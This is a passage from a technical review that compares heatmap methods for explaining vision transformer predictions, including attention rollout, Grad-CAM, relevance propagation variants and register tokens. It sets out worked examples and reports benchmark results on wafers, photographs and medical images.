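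| Model and heatmap | Deletion score | Pixels in random order | RISE heatmap instead | Blurring instead of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout's score was less than half of any Grad-CAM score, and it did better in all three runs and in eight of the nine classes. Rollout still scored 0.216 when Jia and colleagues restricted the test to 140 images that all four models classified correctly. This is some evidence against the possibility that rollout did better because ViT-Tiny, the weakest classifier of the four, made decisions that were easier to explain.

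Grad-CAM was a weak baseline, however. On the two convolutional networks it did no better than a random order, and ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same bright blob in the same corner for every wafer. On Swin-Tiny it worked from a grid of only 2 × 2 cells. Rollout also clearly beat a random order on its own model, which is more impressive than beating Grad-CAM.

RISE scored about 0.1 on all four. This suggests the large differences in the first column come from the heatmap methods rather than the models. It also means rollout missed evidence that RISE found, though RISE needed far more computation. Jia and colleagues accept that a method close to the mechanism is not necessarily the best one available.

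The ranking also changed when the researchers blurred pixels instead of zeroing them. Rollout dropped from first to third, and ResNet18's Grad-CAM came first. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognise, which lowers the score of a map that marks the cluster precisely. That may be right, but rollout's lead still depends on how the test removes a patch.

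### Comparing heatmaps on the same ViT

The main comparison changes both the model and the explanation, so it cannot establish that attention made the difference. Jia and colleagues therefore apply several methods to ViT-Tiny alone in their supplement. The second column comes from a pretrained ViT-Tiny that they fine-tuned to detect defects in photographs of industrial products.

| Heatmap | Deletion score, wafers | Deletion score, product photographs |
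|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

On wafers, both attention maps did better than the random order, so for this model attention routing tracked influence on the decision to some extent. Rollout also did much better than last-layer attention, as expected if much of the evidence reaches the class token before the last layer.

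The Grad-CAM score is probably not evidence about gradients in general. Jia and colleagues applied the method to the last layer. If they used that layer's output, the gradient for every patch token is exactly zero, because the classifier uses only the class token. One of their examples shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this model, and a blank map can't rank pixels better than chance.

Ayyar and colleagues provide a fairer comparison on ViTs that classify photographs, because their version of Grad-CAM avoids this problem by multiplying the last layer's attention by its gradient. On pictures of Mexican buildings, rollout scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.345 vs. 0.414) and insertion (0.848 vs. 0.820). On SALICON, a set of everyday scenes with several objects, the two methods tied on deletion at 0.324 and differed by only 0.001 on insertion. Plain attention can therefore match or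 beat a gradient-based method on natural images, but without the large advantage it had on wafers.

The results on product photographs support this view least. Rollout again beat last-layer attention, but RISE beat both, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model's attention only partly matched the evidence it used after fine-tuning. They tested one training run on 200 images of defective products. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM on any of the other three models. An engineer who checked these heatmaps against the actual defects would still have chosen rollout, because its bright regions overlapped most with the defects, at 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141.

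## The view that attention must be corrected before it explains

Some researchers take a position between these two views. They accept that attention weights contain useful information about a prediction, but they correct the weights before making a heatmap. They may combine the weights with the gradient of the class score or with rules for passing that score backwards through the model, or they may filter out weak attention.

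The argument for using the gradient follows from the formula for a token's direct effect on the class score, αᵢ(g · vᵢ). An attention map shows αᵢ but leaves out g · vᵢ, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to αᵢ. One backward pass computes this gradient for every attention weight in the model. For the photograph of the bird, multiplying each weight by its gradient would make the beak brighter than the sky in the map.

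The product is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. For the scanner that prints its mark in two corners, slightly reducing attention to either mark hardly changes a confident prediction, so both gradients can be close to zero and the map can miss both marks. The gradient also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but the weights in a row sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall.

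### Relevance multiplied by the gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, developed a corrected form of rollout that later comparisons often include. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and works backwards, dividing the relevance at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs add 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

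Chefer and colleagues compute the relevance R of every attention weight and its gradient ∇A. For each layer they form

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and ⁺ sets negative products to zero. The identity matrix I, the multiplication across layers and the use of the class token's row are the same as in rollout.

The following invented numbers show the class token's row in a layer with two heads, excluding its attention to itself. Each cell lists the values for patch a and patch b, in that order.

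| | Attention | Relevance | Gradient | Product, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 1 | 0.30, 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.20 | −1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Mean | 0.35, 0.50 | – | – | 0.15, 0.025 |

With plain averaging, patch b is brighter, mainly because of head 2. But the gradients in head 2 are negative, so more attention from that head would lower the class score. Setting its products to zero removes that head's contribution, and patch a ends up six times as bright as patch b.

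Setting negative products to zero also hides evidence against the class. If they had been kept, the mean for patch b would have been (0.05 − 0.40)/2 = −0.175, so the patch counted against the class on balance, but the heatmap shows it as weak support. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, criticise a later version of the method for leaving out such opposing evidence. They also object to multiplying relevance by the gradient. Relevance already reflects how strongly something affected the score, so the product comes close to squaring that influence.

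Plain LRP has two problems in a transformer. Attention multiplies weights by values, and if both factors receive full credit for the result, the total relevance doubles. In a skip connection, two large numbers may almost cancel. If 101 and −100 add up to 1, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them 101 and −100, and such numbers can grow from layer to layer. Chefer and colleagues instead divide the incoming relevance between the two inputs according to their absolute size, which gives them 0.502 and 0.498. The numbers stay small, but the input that lowered the output now has positive relevance.

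To test the heatmaps, they removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from each of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. The table gives the scores for ViT-Base in per cent.

| Heatmap | Brightest pixels removed first (lower is better) | Darkest pixels removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
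| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Full method | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Attention weights instead of the gradient | 18.2 | 52.9 |
| Full method, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |

The full method beat rollout by only 3 points on the first test and 1 point on the second. Relevance without the gradient achieved more than half of the gain on the first test but did slightly worse than rollout on the second. The last row is more striking because correcting the last layer alone lowered the first score from 24.0 to 18.0, and adding the other layers lowered it by only one more point.

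The Grad-CAM result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM in its usual form. Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class token's attention in the last layer, treating each head as a feature map, because the final patch tokens have zero gradients. Their baseline was therefore also a kind of corrected attention map, with one gradient weight for each head.

In a follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf dropped relevance and multiplied the attention weights by their gradients directly. This version needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas Ayyar and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for the original method.

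### Relevance through the whole model

Achtibat and colleagues go further and drop rollout. Their method, AttnLRP, passes the class score back to the pixels through every operation in the model, including the MLPs that attention maps leave out. Attention weights still affect the heatmap, but it no longer displays them.

At the weighted sum of value vectors, each term αᵢvᵢ receives relevance in proportion to its size. AttnLRP gives half of it to the weight and half to the value, which avoids the doubling without any rescaling. The value's half goes back to the token that supplied the content. The weight's half passes through the softmax to the match score sᵢ by the rule

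R(sᵢ) = sᵢ(R(αᵢ) − αᵢ Σⱼ R(αⱼ))

and from there to the queries and keys. The earlier FlashAttention example had three tokens and an output of 2.79. If the relevance of that output is also 2.79, it divides as follows:

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Relevance of the value | Relevance of the weight | Relevance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.19 |
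| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

An attention map would show the first token as by far the brightest. But its value is the smallest, so raising its score would take weight away from larger values and lower the output. The score's negative relevance reflects this effect, which an attention map cannot show.

The relevance of the scores totals −0.92, although the weights passed on 1.39. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden constant, because a softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero. They report that most earlier rules, which forced the totals to match, could become numerically unstable.

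The zero for the third token is harder to defend. Adding 1 to all three scores would leave the weights and the output unchanged, but the rule would then give the third score a relevance of 0.32. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) illustrates this kind of problem with a simpler case, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the result is split equally at each multiplication, the three numbers receive 12, 6 and 6 when the program computes 2 × (3 × 4), but 6, 6 and 12 when it computes (2 × 3) × 4. Two programs that always give the same answer can therefore have different explanations. AttnLRP follows the computation more completely than rollout does, but its result still depends on choices that the model's behaviour does not determine.

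For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues also use a variant of the rule for linear layers that gives positive contributions more weight, because the relevance maps are otherwise noisy. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the ordinary rule there.

### Filtering the attention

Ayyar and colleagues' method, RFEM, corrects attention without relevance rules. It runs rollout separately for each head, multiplying head 1 of every layer together, then head 2 of every layer, and so on. For each of the 12 resulting tables, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entries, then sets entries of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and the rest to 0. The heatmap is the sum of the filtered tables, each multiplied by its highest value before filtering. RFEM needs only the forward pass. A second version, RFEM-Class, also needs a backward pass because it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients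 before the rollout.

The filter treats unusually high values as evidence and the rest as noise. That suits a photograph with one object better than a diagnosis that depends on faint changes across both lungs. The choice of K also affects the result. Ayyar and colleagues tried values from −0.5 to 2 on their photographs of Mexican buildings and found that 0.5 to 1 generally worked best.

Keeping the heads separate is harder to justify. Head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. Renumbering the heads in one layer would change the heatmap without changing any prediction.

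The results were still good. The gradient-weighted rollout in the table is a method called SAW, which uses the gradients without the filter. The everyday scenes come from the SALICON dataset.

| Heatmap | Forward, backward passes | Deletion, buildings | Insertion, buildings | Deletion, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1, 0 | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 1, 0 | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
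| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1, 1 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 1, 1 | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.321 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 2, 1 | 0.325 | 0.867 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 2, 1 | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.312 |

On the buildings, the gradient alone improved rollout's deletion score by 0.049, and the filter alone by 0.022. For insertion, the filter helped slightly more than the gradient. On the everyday scenes, most of the methods were nearly tied. AttnLRP had the best deletion score there but by far the worst insertion score on the buildings. Its results there varied so much between images that it may have failed completely on some.

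Ayyar and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each method by taking the area under the curve for removing the map's darkest pixels first and subtracting the area for removing its brightest pixels first, so higher scores are better. AttnLRP scored 8.69, RFEM-Class 8.33 and RFEM 8.05, and no other method scored above 7.90. A map with the same bright spot in the centre for every photograph scored 1.26. RFEM's result supports the idea that some of rollout's errors are noise, which a program can remove without a backward pass.

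They argue that agreement with human perception should come before other criteria, because people are the ones who look at the maps. On the buildings, RFEM-Class had a correlation of 0.49 with recorded eye movements, compared with 0.41 for rollout. Such agreement is useful for a map that has to look clear, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Choosing heads and layers

Rollout weights all heads equally, even if the prediction hardly depends on some of them. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) instead weights each head by the total size of its gradients, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. It uses the same weight for a given head number in every layer, so it has the same numbering problem as RFEM. The weights also ignore the sign of the gradient, so a head that counts strongly against the predicted class receives a large weight.

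The test used a ViT-Large and small photographs from 200 classes. Weighting the heads lowered rollout's deletion score from 12.2% to 10.6% and raised its insertion score from 12.0% to 12.2%, both improvements. Grad-CAM had a better deletion score, 10.1%, but the worst insertion score, 10.8%. It also had the highest rate of cases in which the model became more confident when it saw only the highlighted parts of the image, 66% compared with 56% for weighted rollout.

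Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) also select layers in *FocusViT*. In each layer, they multiply attention by its gradient, drop the negative products, and weight the heads by the size of their gradients. They then add up the results from a starting layer onwards. They choose the starting layer by trying different ones on a validation set and keeping the one with the best score on a faithfulness metric such as deletion or insertion. They use these scores to select layers, but not to weight heads.

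Skipping early layers is meant to remove noise, and adding layers instead of multiplying them keeps small numbers from shrinking towards zero. But unlike rollout, a sum of layers does not trace content that has moved between patch tokens.

The published formula uses the gradient of the loss. The loss rises when the score of the correct class falls, so keeping the positive products would keep the evidence against that class. Ali and colleagues refer to class scores elsewhere, and their program presumably uses those instead of the loss.

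FocusViT was tested on photographs of flowers, dogs, pets, indoor scenes and general objects. The main measure was the correlation between the heatmap's values for random groups of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are hidden. FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five datasets, between 0.034 and 0.156, while the best competing method scored between 0.015 and 0.046. The gains are consistent, but even 0.156 is a weak correlation, and on the indoor scenes FocusViT scored only 0.050 against rollout's 0.046. The comparison tests the complete method, so it does not show how much the choice of layers contributed.

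### Tests on medical images

Komorowski and colleagues included the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf in their chest X-ray study. The method's corrected maps had an average correlation of 0.16 with the model's response to hidden regions, compared with 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME. The comparison if anything favours rollout, because they used the absolute value of its correlation, which could only raise its score. The corrected maps scored 0.22 for healthy lungs and 0.20 for other infections, but only 0.07 for COVID-19.

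In an earlier user study, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) asked three radiologists to look for a collapsed lung on 160 chest X-rays, first with a ViT's prediction and then with a heatmap as well. The heatmaps combined attention with gradients, using the method from the 2021 follow-up by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The radiologists never saw plain attention or ordinary rollout, so the study is not evidence in favour of plain attention, though its title makes it easy to read that way.

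The radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful, compared with 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. When the model had correctly found a collapsed lung, the figures were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. Most of the difference came from wrong predictions, for which the figures were 45% and 30%. This may be the more valuable result, since a doctor has most to gain from a map when the model is wrong. The effect on diagnosis was tiny. With the attention-based maps, the radiologists correctly identified a collapsed lung in 86 of 135 readings instead of 83.

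Wollek and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the brightest patches first. On the dataset that the radiologists saw, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 for the corrected attention maps and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, and the attention maps also had the smaller area on two other datasets. Both kinds of map sometimes highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung, revealing the sort of shortcut that a faithful explanation should show. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a model that relies on them detects patients who have already been diagnosed.

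A more recent comparison favours Grad-CAM. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned four pretrained models to classify blood cells and breast ultrasound images. They compared Grad-CAM, computed from the activations of a transformer layer, with gradient-weighted rollout. Each table cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score.

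| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient-weighted rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27, 0.75 | 0.36, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.50 |

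Barekatain and Glocker conclude that DINO with Grad-CAM gives the most faithful and best localised explanations, and it has the best scores in both datasets. They also write that Grad-CAM did consistently better across all four models, but this does not match their own figures. Gradient-weighted rollout had the better deletion score on both datasets for the ordinary ViT and Swin. On the blood cells, Grad-CAM was no better on either score for these two models.

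Comparing deletion scores between DINO and the other models also confuses the quality of the heatmap with the model's sensitivity to missing pixels. A model that loses confidence quickly whenever pixels are removed will get a low deletion score with almost any heatmap, and the two effects can't be separated without also scoring each model with pixels deleted in random order. DINO was also less accurate than the ordinary ViT on the ultrasound images, at 81% compared with 87%, so a hospital would need a good reason to choose it for its clearer heatmaps.

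### What the correction costs

All of these methods except RFEM's forward-only version need a backward pass, which roughly triples the computation for each image. Ali and colleagues report that FocusViT takes only 12% longer than rollout. That is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless fixed overhead made up most of both timings.

Gradient-weighted rollout also needs more memory for large images. Ordinary rollout can average the heads after each layer and delete the original attention weights. Gradient-weighted rollout has to keep those weights or recompute them, because it needs each head's gradients, which are available only after the forward pass. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the weights take up 4.8 GB.

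The maps also become less stable. Ayyar and colleagues measured how much a heatmap can change relative to a small change in the image. On the buildings, the figure was 2.3 for rollout, 3.8 for gradient-weighted rollout and 13.5 for the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. Some of this instability may be justified, since a faithful map should change when the evidence the model uses changes.

Once a program runs a backward pass, ordinary Grad-CAM takes about as much compute as corrected attention and still works with fused kernels. Using attention is then worthwhile only if it makes the map more faithful, and the evidence on this is mixed. Chefer and Ayyar and their colleagues measured large gains over Grad-CAM, but over the version built from attention weights. Barekatain and Glocker compared gradient-weighted rollout with Grad-CAM on a layer's activations, and rollout did better in some comparisons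 and worse in others.

The extra computation is small if only the last layer's map is corrected. Attention in that layer affects the prediction only through the class token, so the backward pass only has to go through the classifier, the final MLP and the linear map that mixes the heads, and only for that token. In ViT-B/16, this takes less than 6 million multiply-adds, or 0.03% of the forward pass. The program can still use the fused kernel, because it can recompute the class token's attention row from the saved queries and keys and calculate each gradient as g · vᵢ from the saved values. In the ImageNet test by Chefer and colleagues, correcting only the last layer gave a score of 18.0, better than the 20.1 for uncorrected rollout through all twelve layers.

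## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

In a simplified example, a ViT's last layer has one attention head and no MLP after it, and the photograph has only three patches. The class token gives patch A a weight of 0.70, patch B 0.20 and patch C 0.10. If it received all the attention, patch A's value vector would add 0.1 to the class score, patch B's 3.0 and patch C's −2.0. Each patch's contribution, αᵢ(g · vᵢ) in the earlier sections, is its weight times that amount.

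| Patch | Weight | Effect of its value | Contribution | Score without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 0.74 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.47. Patch A is 3.5 times as bright as patch B on the attention map, but B contributes almost nine times as much to the score.

The last column removes one patch and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. Without A, B gets a weight of 0.67 and C gets 0.33, and the score rises from 0.47 to 1.33. The patch with the most attention was holding the score down, even though its own contribution was positive, because it took attention away from B. If s is the score with all the patches and uᵢ the effect of patch i's value, removing that patch changes the score by

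αᵢ(s − uᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ)

The score therefore falls only if uᵢ is greater than s. For patch A, uᵢ is 0.1 and s is 0.47, so the score rises. A large weight makes the change larger but does not affect its direction. "Contribution" could also reasonably mean either the +0.07 that A supplied to the score or the 0.86 by which A's presence lowered it.

### How much the values differ in practice

If the values were equal, the attention weights would rank the patches correctly, so it matters how much values differ in trained models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They took each value vector after the linear map that mixes the heads and multiplied its length by the attention weight.

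The vectors typically ranged in length from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for their head, so a weight more than about 1.6 times as large as another would usually outweigh the difference in length. In the head with the widest relative spread, however, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

For ordinary words, which made up 89% of the cases, weight and length were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. The correlation was −0.69 for the token that separates passages, which received a lot of attention but had short value vectors, so little of its content reached the output. The class token (−0.34) and punctuation (−0.25) showed the same pattern more weakly. BERT's weights were most misleading for a few special tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to the separator as a way for a head to do nothing, since a head cannot lower its total attention below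 1.

The values also reduced the influence of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost uncorrelated with attention weight (0.06). A map of the weights therefore doesn't show this reduction.

*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) applied the same weighting by length to a ViT for driving. But length has no sign, so in the three-patch example this weighting would give 0.07, 0.60 and 0.20. Patch C would look like stronger evidence for the class than A, although C counts against it. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the class.

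Two recent methods keep the direction of each patch's contribution. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes each patch's signed contribution to the class score, relative to the average score of all classes. It counts only direct paths from a patch token to the class token and reports the rest as a residual. *TraceCLIP* (2026) applies the idea to CLIP, which represents images and text in one vector space. It keeps each patch's contribution as a vector in that space and compares it with the vector for a word or phrase.

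### What LIME and gradients measure instead

For a very simple model, the difference between attention and other explanations can be worked out exactly or nearly so. Lopardo and colleagues did this for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, without skip connections or MLPs. For text, LIME replaces some of the words with a placeholder. With one head, the coefficient of word t in LIME's linear model is approximately

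(3/2) · w(αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

where w is the final linear map, and αₕ and vₕ are the weight and value of the placeholder in the same position. The first part, w(αₜvₜ), is the word's contribution as in the table. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME ranks the words by their contributions. A word whose value has no effect on the output gets a coefficient near zero, however much attention it receives. The formula holds for long texts in which no word has a dominant weight, so it would be a poor approximation for only three patches.

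The gradient has two parts, because changing a word slightly changes both its value and its key. The first part is the attention weight times the effect of the value. The second comes from the change in the word's own weight and depends on the difference between the word's value and the weighted average of all the values. In the three-patch example, the quantity corresponding to this second part, αᵢ(uᵢ − s), is −0.26 for A, 0.51 for B and −0.25 for C. The changes from removing each patch have the opposite signs, because raising a patch's match score is the reverse of removing it.

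All these formulas contain the attention weight as a factor. In a one-layer model, all three methods therefore give almost no importance to a word with almost no attention, unless its value is very large. Attention weights are better at ruling words out than at ranking the rest. In one film review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while every gradient method and LIME ranked a different word first. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than the weights alone, but warn that their analysis may not apply to deeper models.

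### The skip connection's share

Rollout weights a token's old content and the attention output equally in every layer. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, note that some versions leave out the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a token keeps none of its old content.

The choice of share can reverse a map. In the earlier example with two layers and three tokens, rollout gave patch a 0.29 and patch b 0.25. Suppose attention supplies only 10% of each updated token. The class token's row in the second layer becomes 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06, and the result is:

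- patch a: 0.92 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.060
- patch b: 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.92 = 0.074

Patch b is now brighter, although no attention weight has changed. Content that moves from patch a through patch b to the class token passes through attention twice, so its share shrinks from 0.09 to less than 0.004.

The error also builds up over the layers. With equal shares, a token keeps at least (1/2)¹², or 0.02%, of its original content after twelve layers. If attention supplied one eleventh in each layer, the token would keep at least 32%. The real shares vary with the token, the layer and the image. A program could estimate them from the vectors' lengths, but only roughly, because two long vectors can partly cancel.

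### What the MLPs do

Attention maps leave out the MLPs, which perform 64% of the multiply-adds in a layer of ViT-B/16. The MLPs cannot move content between tokens, but they can change how much that content affects the output.

Suppose a neuron in the class token's MLP outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Patch a supplies 0.9 and patch b supplies 0.4, so the neuron outputs 0.3. Removing either patch would reduce the output to zero, even though patch b supplies less than a third of the input. Any map that divides the credit 0.9 to 0.4 therefore describes the input correctly but misrepresents what the output depended on.

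MLPs in earlier layers can also determine where attention goes later, as the bright spots discussed below demonstrate.

### When a token no longer represents its patch

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows that the output of attention splits exactly into one part per token. Each part is the contribution of a single patch only if its token still holds just what the model would compute from that patch alone. Only the tokens that enter the first layer meet this condition.

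*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) makes a related argument about maps that apply the classifier to each patch token separately. It constructs a transformer with a parameter whose sign does not affect the class token's score but determines whether a patch token's score rises or falls with a class-specific quantity at that position. Two models that differ only in this sign make the same prediction but produce opposite maps. The example is artificial, but it proves that a correct prediction does not guarantee that the patch tokens can be read as local evidence.

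Models vary widely in how much information about location their final patch tokens keep. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to guess a patch's original position from its final token. For ordinary tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, the guess was exactly right 45% of the time and off by less than one patch on average. For a medium-sized DeiT-III, a ViT trained with labels, it was exactly right only 7.5% of the time and off by 4.3 patches on average. Always guessing the centre of DeiT-III's 14 × 14 grid would have been off by an average of 5.35 patches.

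DINOv2 is trained partly to reconstruct masked patches, which rewards local detail. In a classifier that uses only the class token, training does not reward the last layer for keeping the patch tokens local. The 7.5% figure therefore probably understates how local the tokens are when they enter the last layer. Even so, a last-layer map of a model trained only with labels needs separate evidence that its cells still correspond to their patches.

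### Background patches as storage

Some tokens appear to stop representing their patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III, often on empty sky or a plain wall. The original DINO's maps had none, so the clean maps that made attention maps popular came from an unusual model.

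In the largest version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers, the bright spots corresponded to tokens whose final vectors were about ten times as long as those of other tokens. These high-norm tokens made up 2.37% of all patch tokens. They became distinct around layer 15, appeared only after the first third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. Their patches closely resembled neighbouring ones, so the model could discard their content and lose little information about the picture.

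Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what they contained.

| Test on DINOv2 | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position guessed correctly | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from original position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
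| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

One token from an empty part of the background was enough to identify the model of a car 85% of the time, which would have been impossible from the pixels in that patch alone. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the transformer overwrites the tokens of redundant patches and uses them to store and process information about the whole image.

A bright spot on the sky can therefore accurately show which token the class token attended to while misleading readers about which pixels mattered. Rollout could in principle trace the stored information back to the car if the attention weights in earlier layers reflected how much content moved between tokens.

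As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model somewhere else to store this information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. The registers start from learned values, as the class token does, and the model discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots, and they used four in their main experiments. The table also gives results for LOST, a method that finds objects from a model's patch features without labels.

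| Model | ImageNet accuracy, without and with registers | Objects found by LOST, without and with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7%, 84.7% | 11.7%, 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2%, 78.1% | 38.8%, 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3%, 84.8% | 35.3%, 55.4% |

The three models classified images about as well as before. Finding objects became much easier in two of them but slightly harder in OpenCLIP, even though its high-norm tokens had also disappeared. The classification and object-finding scores don't measure faithfulness.

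Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. They also found that smaller models such as OpenCLIP-B can have high-norm tokens, so model size alone does not cause them. High attention does not always coincide with high norm, either. In DINOv2-L, one patch dominated the attention map although its token's norm was not unusually high, so filtering out high-norm tokens would not remove that bright spot.

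### Moving the bright spots without retraining

Darcet and colleagues' method of adding registers requires retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the long vectors in existing models. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these vectors appeared after the MLP in layer 6, and the strong attention to them followed. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on the patches with long vectors.

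Jiang and colleagues then changed ten such neurons while the model was running. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the strong attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange several bright spots in the shape of a heart. Changing a few neurons can therefore determine where an attention map is brightest, regardless of what the photograph shows there.

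Jiang and colleagues also moved the activations to an extra token outside the image, which started as a vector of zeros. This cleaned up the maps, and ViT-B/16 classified 71.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, as before. The model therefore hadn't needed the background patches under the bright spots as evidence. When they set the neurons to zero without moving their activations, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model needed the activations somewhere.

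The method does not always work in one step. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found two sources of high-norm tokens in SigLIP2, a newer model that matches images with text, and had to apply the method repeatedly.

Current models still develop these high-norm tokens if nothing prevents it. According to *DINOv3* (2025), they reappeared in the background when its developers scaled the model up to 7 billion parameters. Adding four registers removed them. ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, and a score for labelling every pixel fell from 53.2 to 53.0. Adding learned terms to the keys and values instead worked less well and left some high-norm patches, so the developers used registers throughout.

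Registers don't guarantee a clean map either. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained ViTs with registers and an additional loss that encourages attention outside a chosen region. One model's attention, averaged over the ImageNet validation photographs, still had a bright spot in the top left corner. The spot disappeared when they combined this loss with a second one.

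### Large weights on registers and sinks

In DINOv3, registers receive a large share of the attention but seem to contribute little that is specific to the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that 29.1% of the class token's last-layer attention in DINOv3 went to its registers, compared with 17.9% in DINOv2 with registers. Heatmaps normally leave registers out, so a viewer would not know that this attention was missing.

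Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' vectors after every layer and then classified ImageNet photographs with a linear classifier. These are the results for small models:

| Registers replaced by | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

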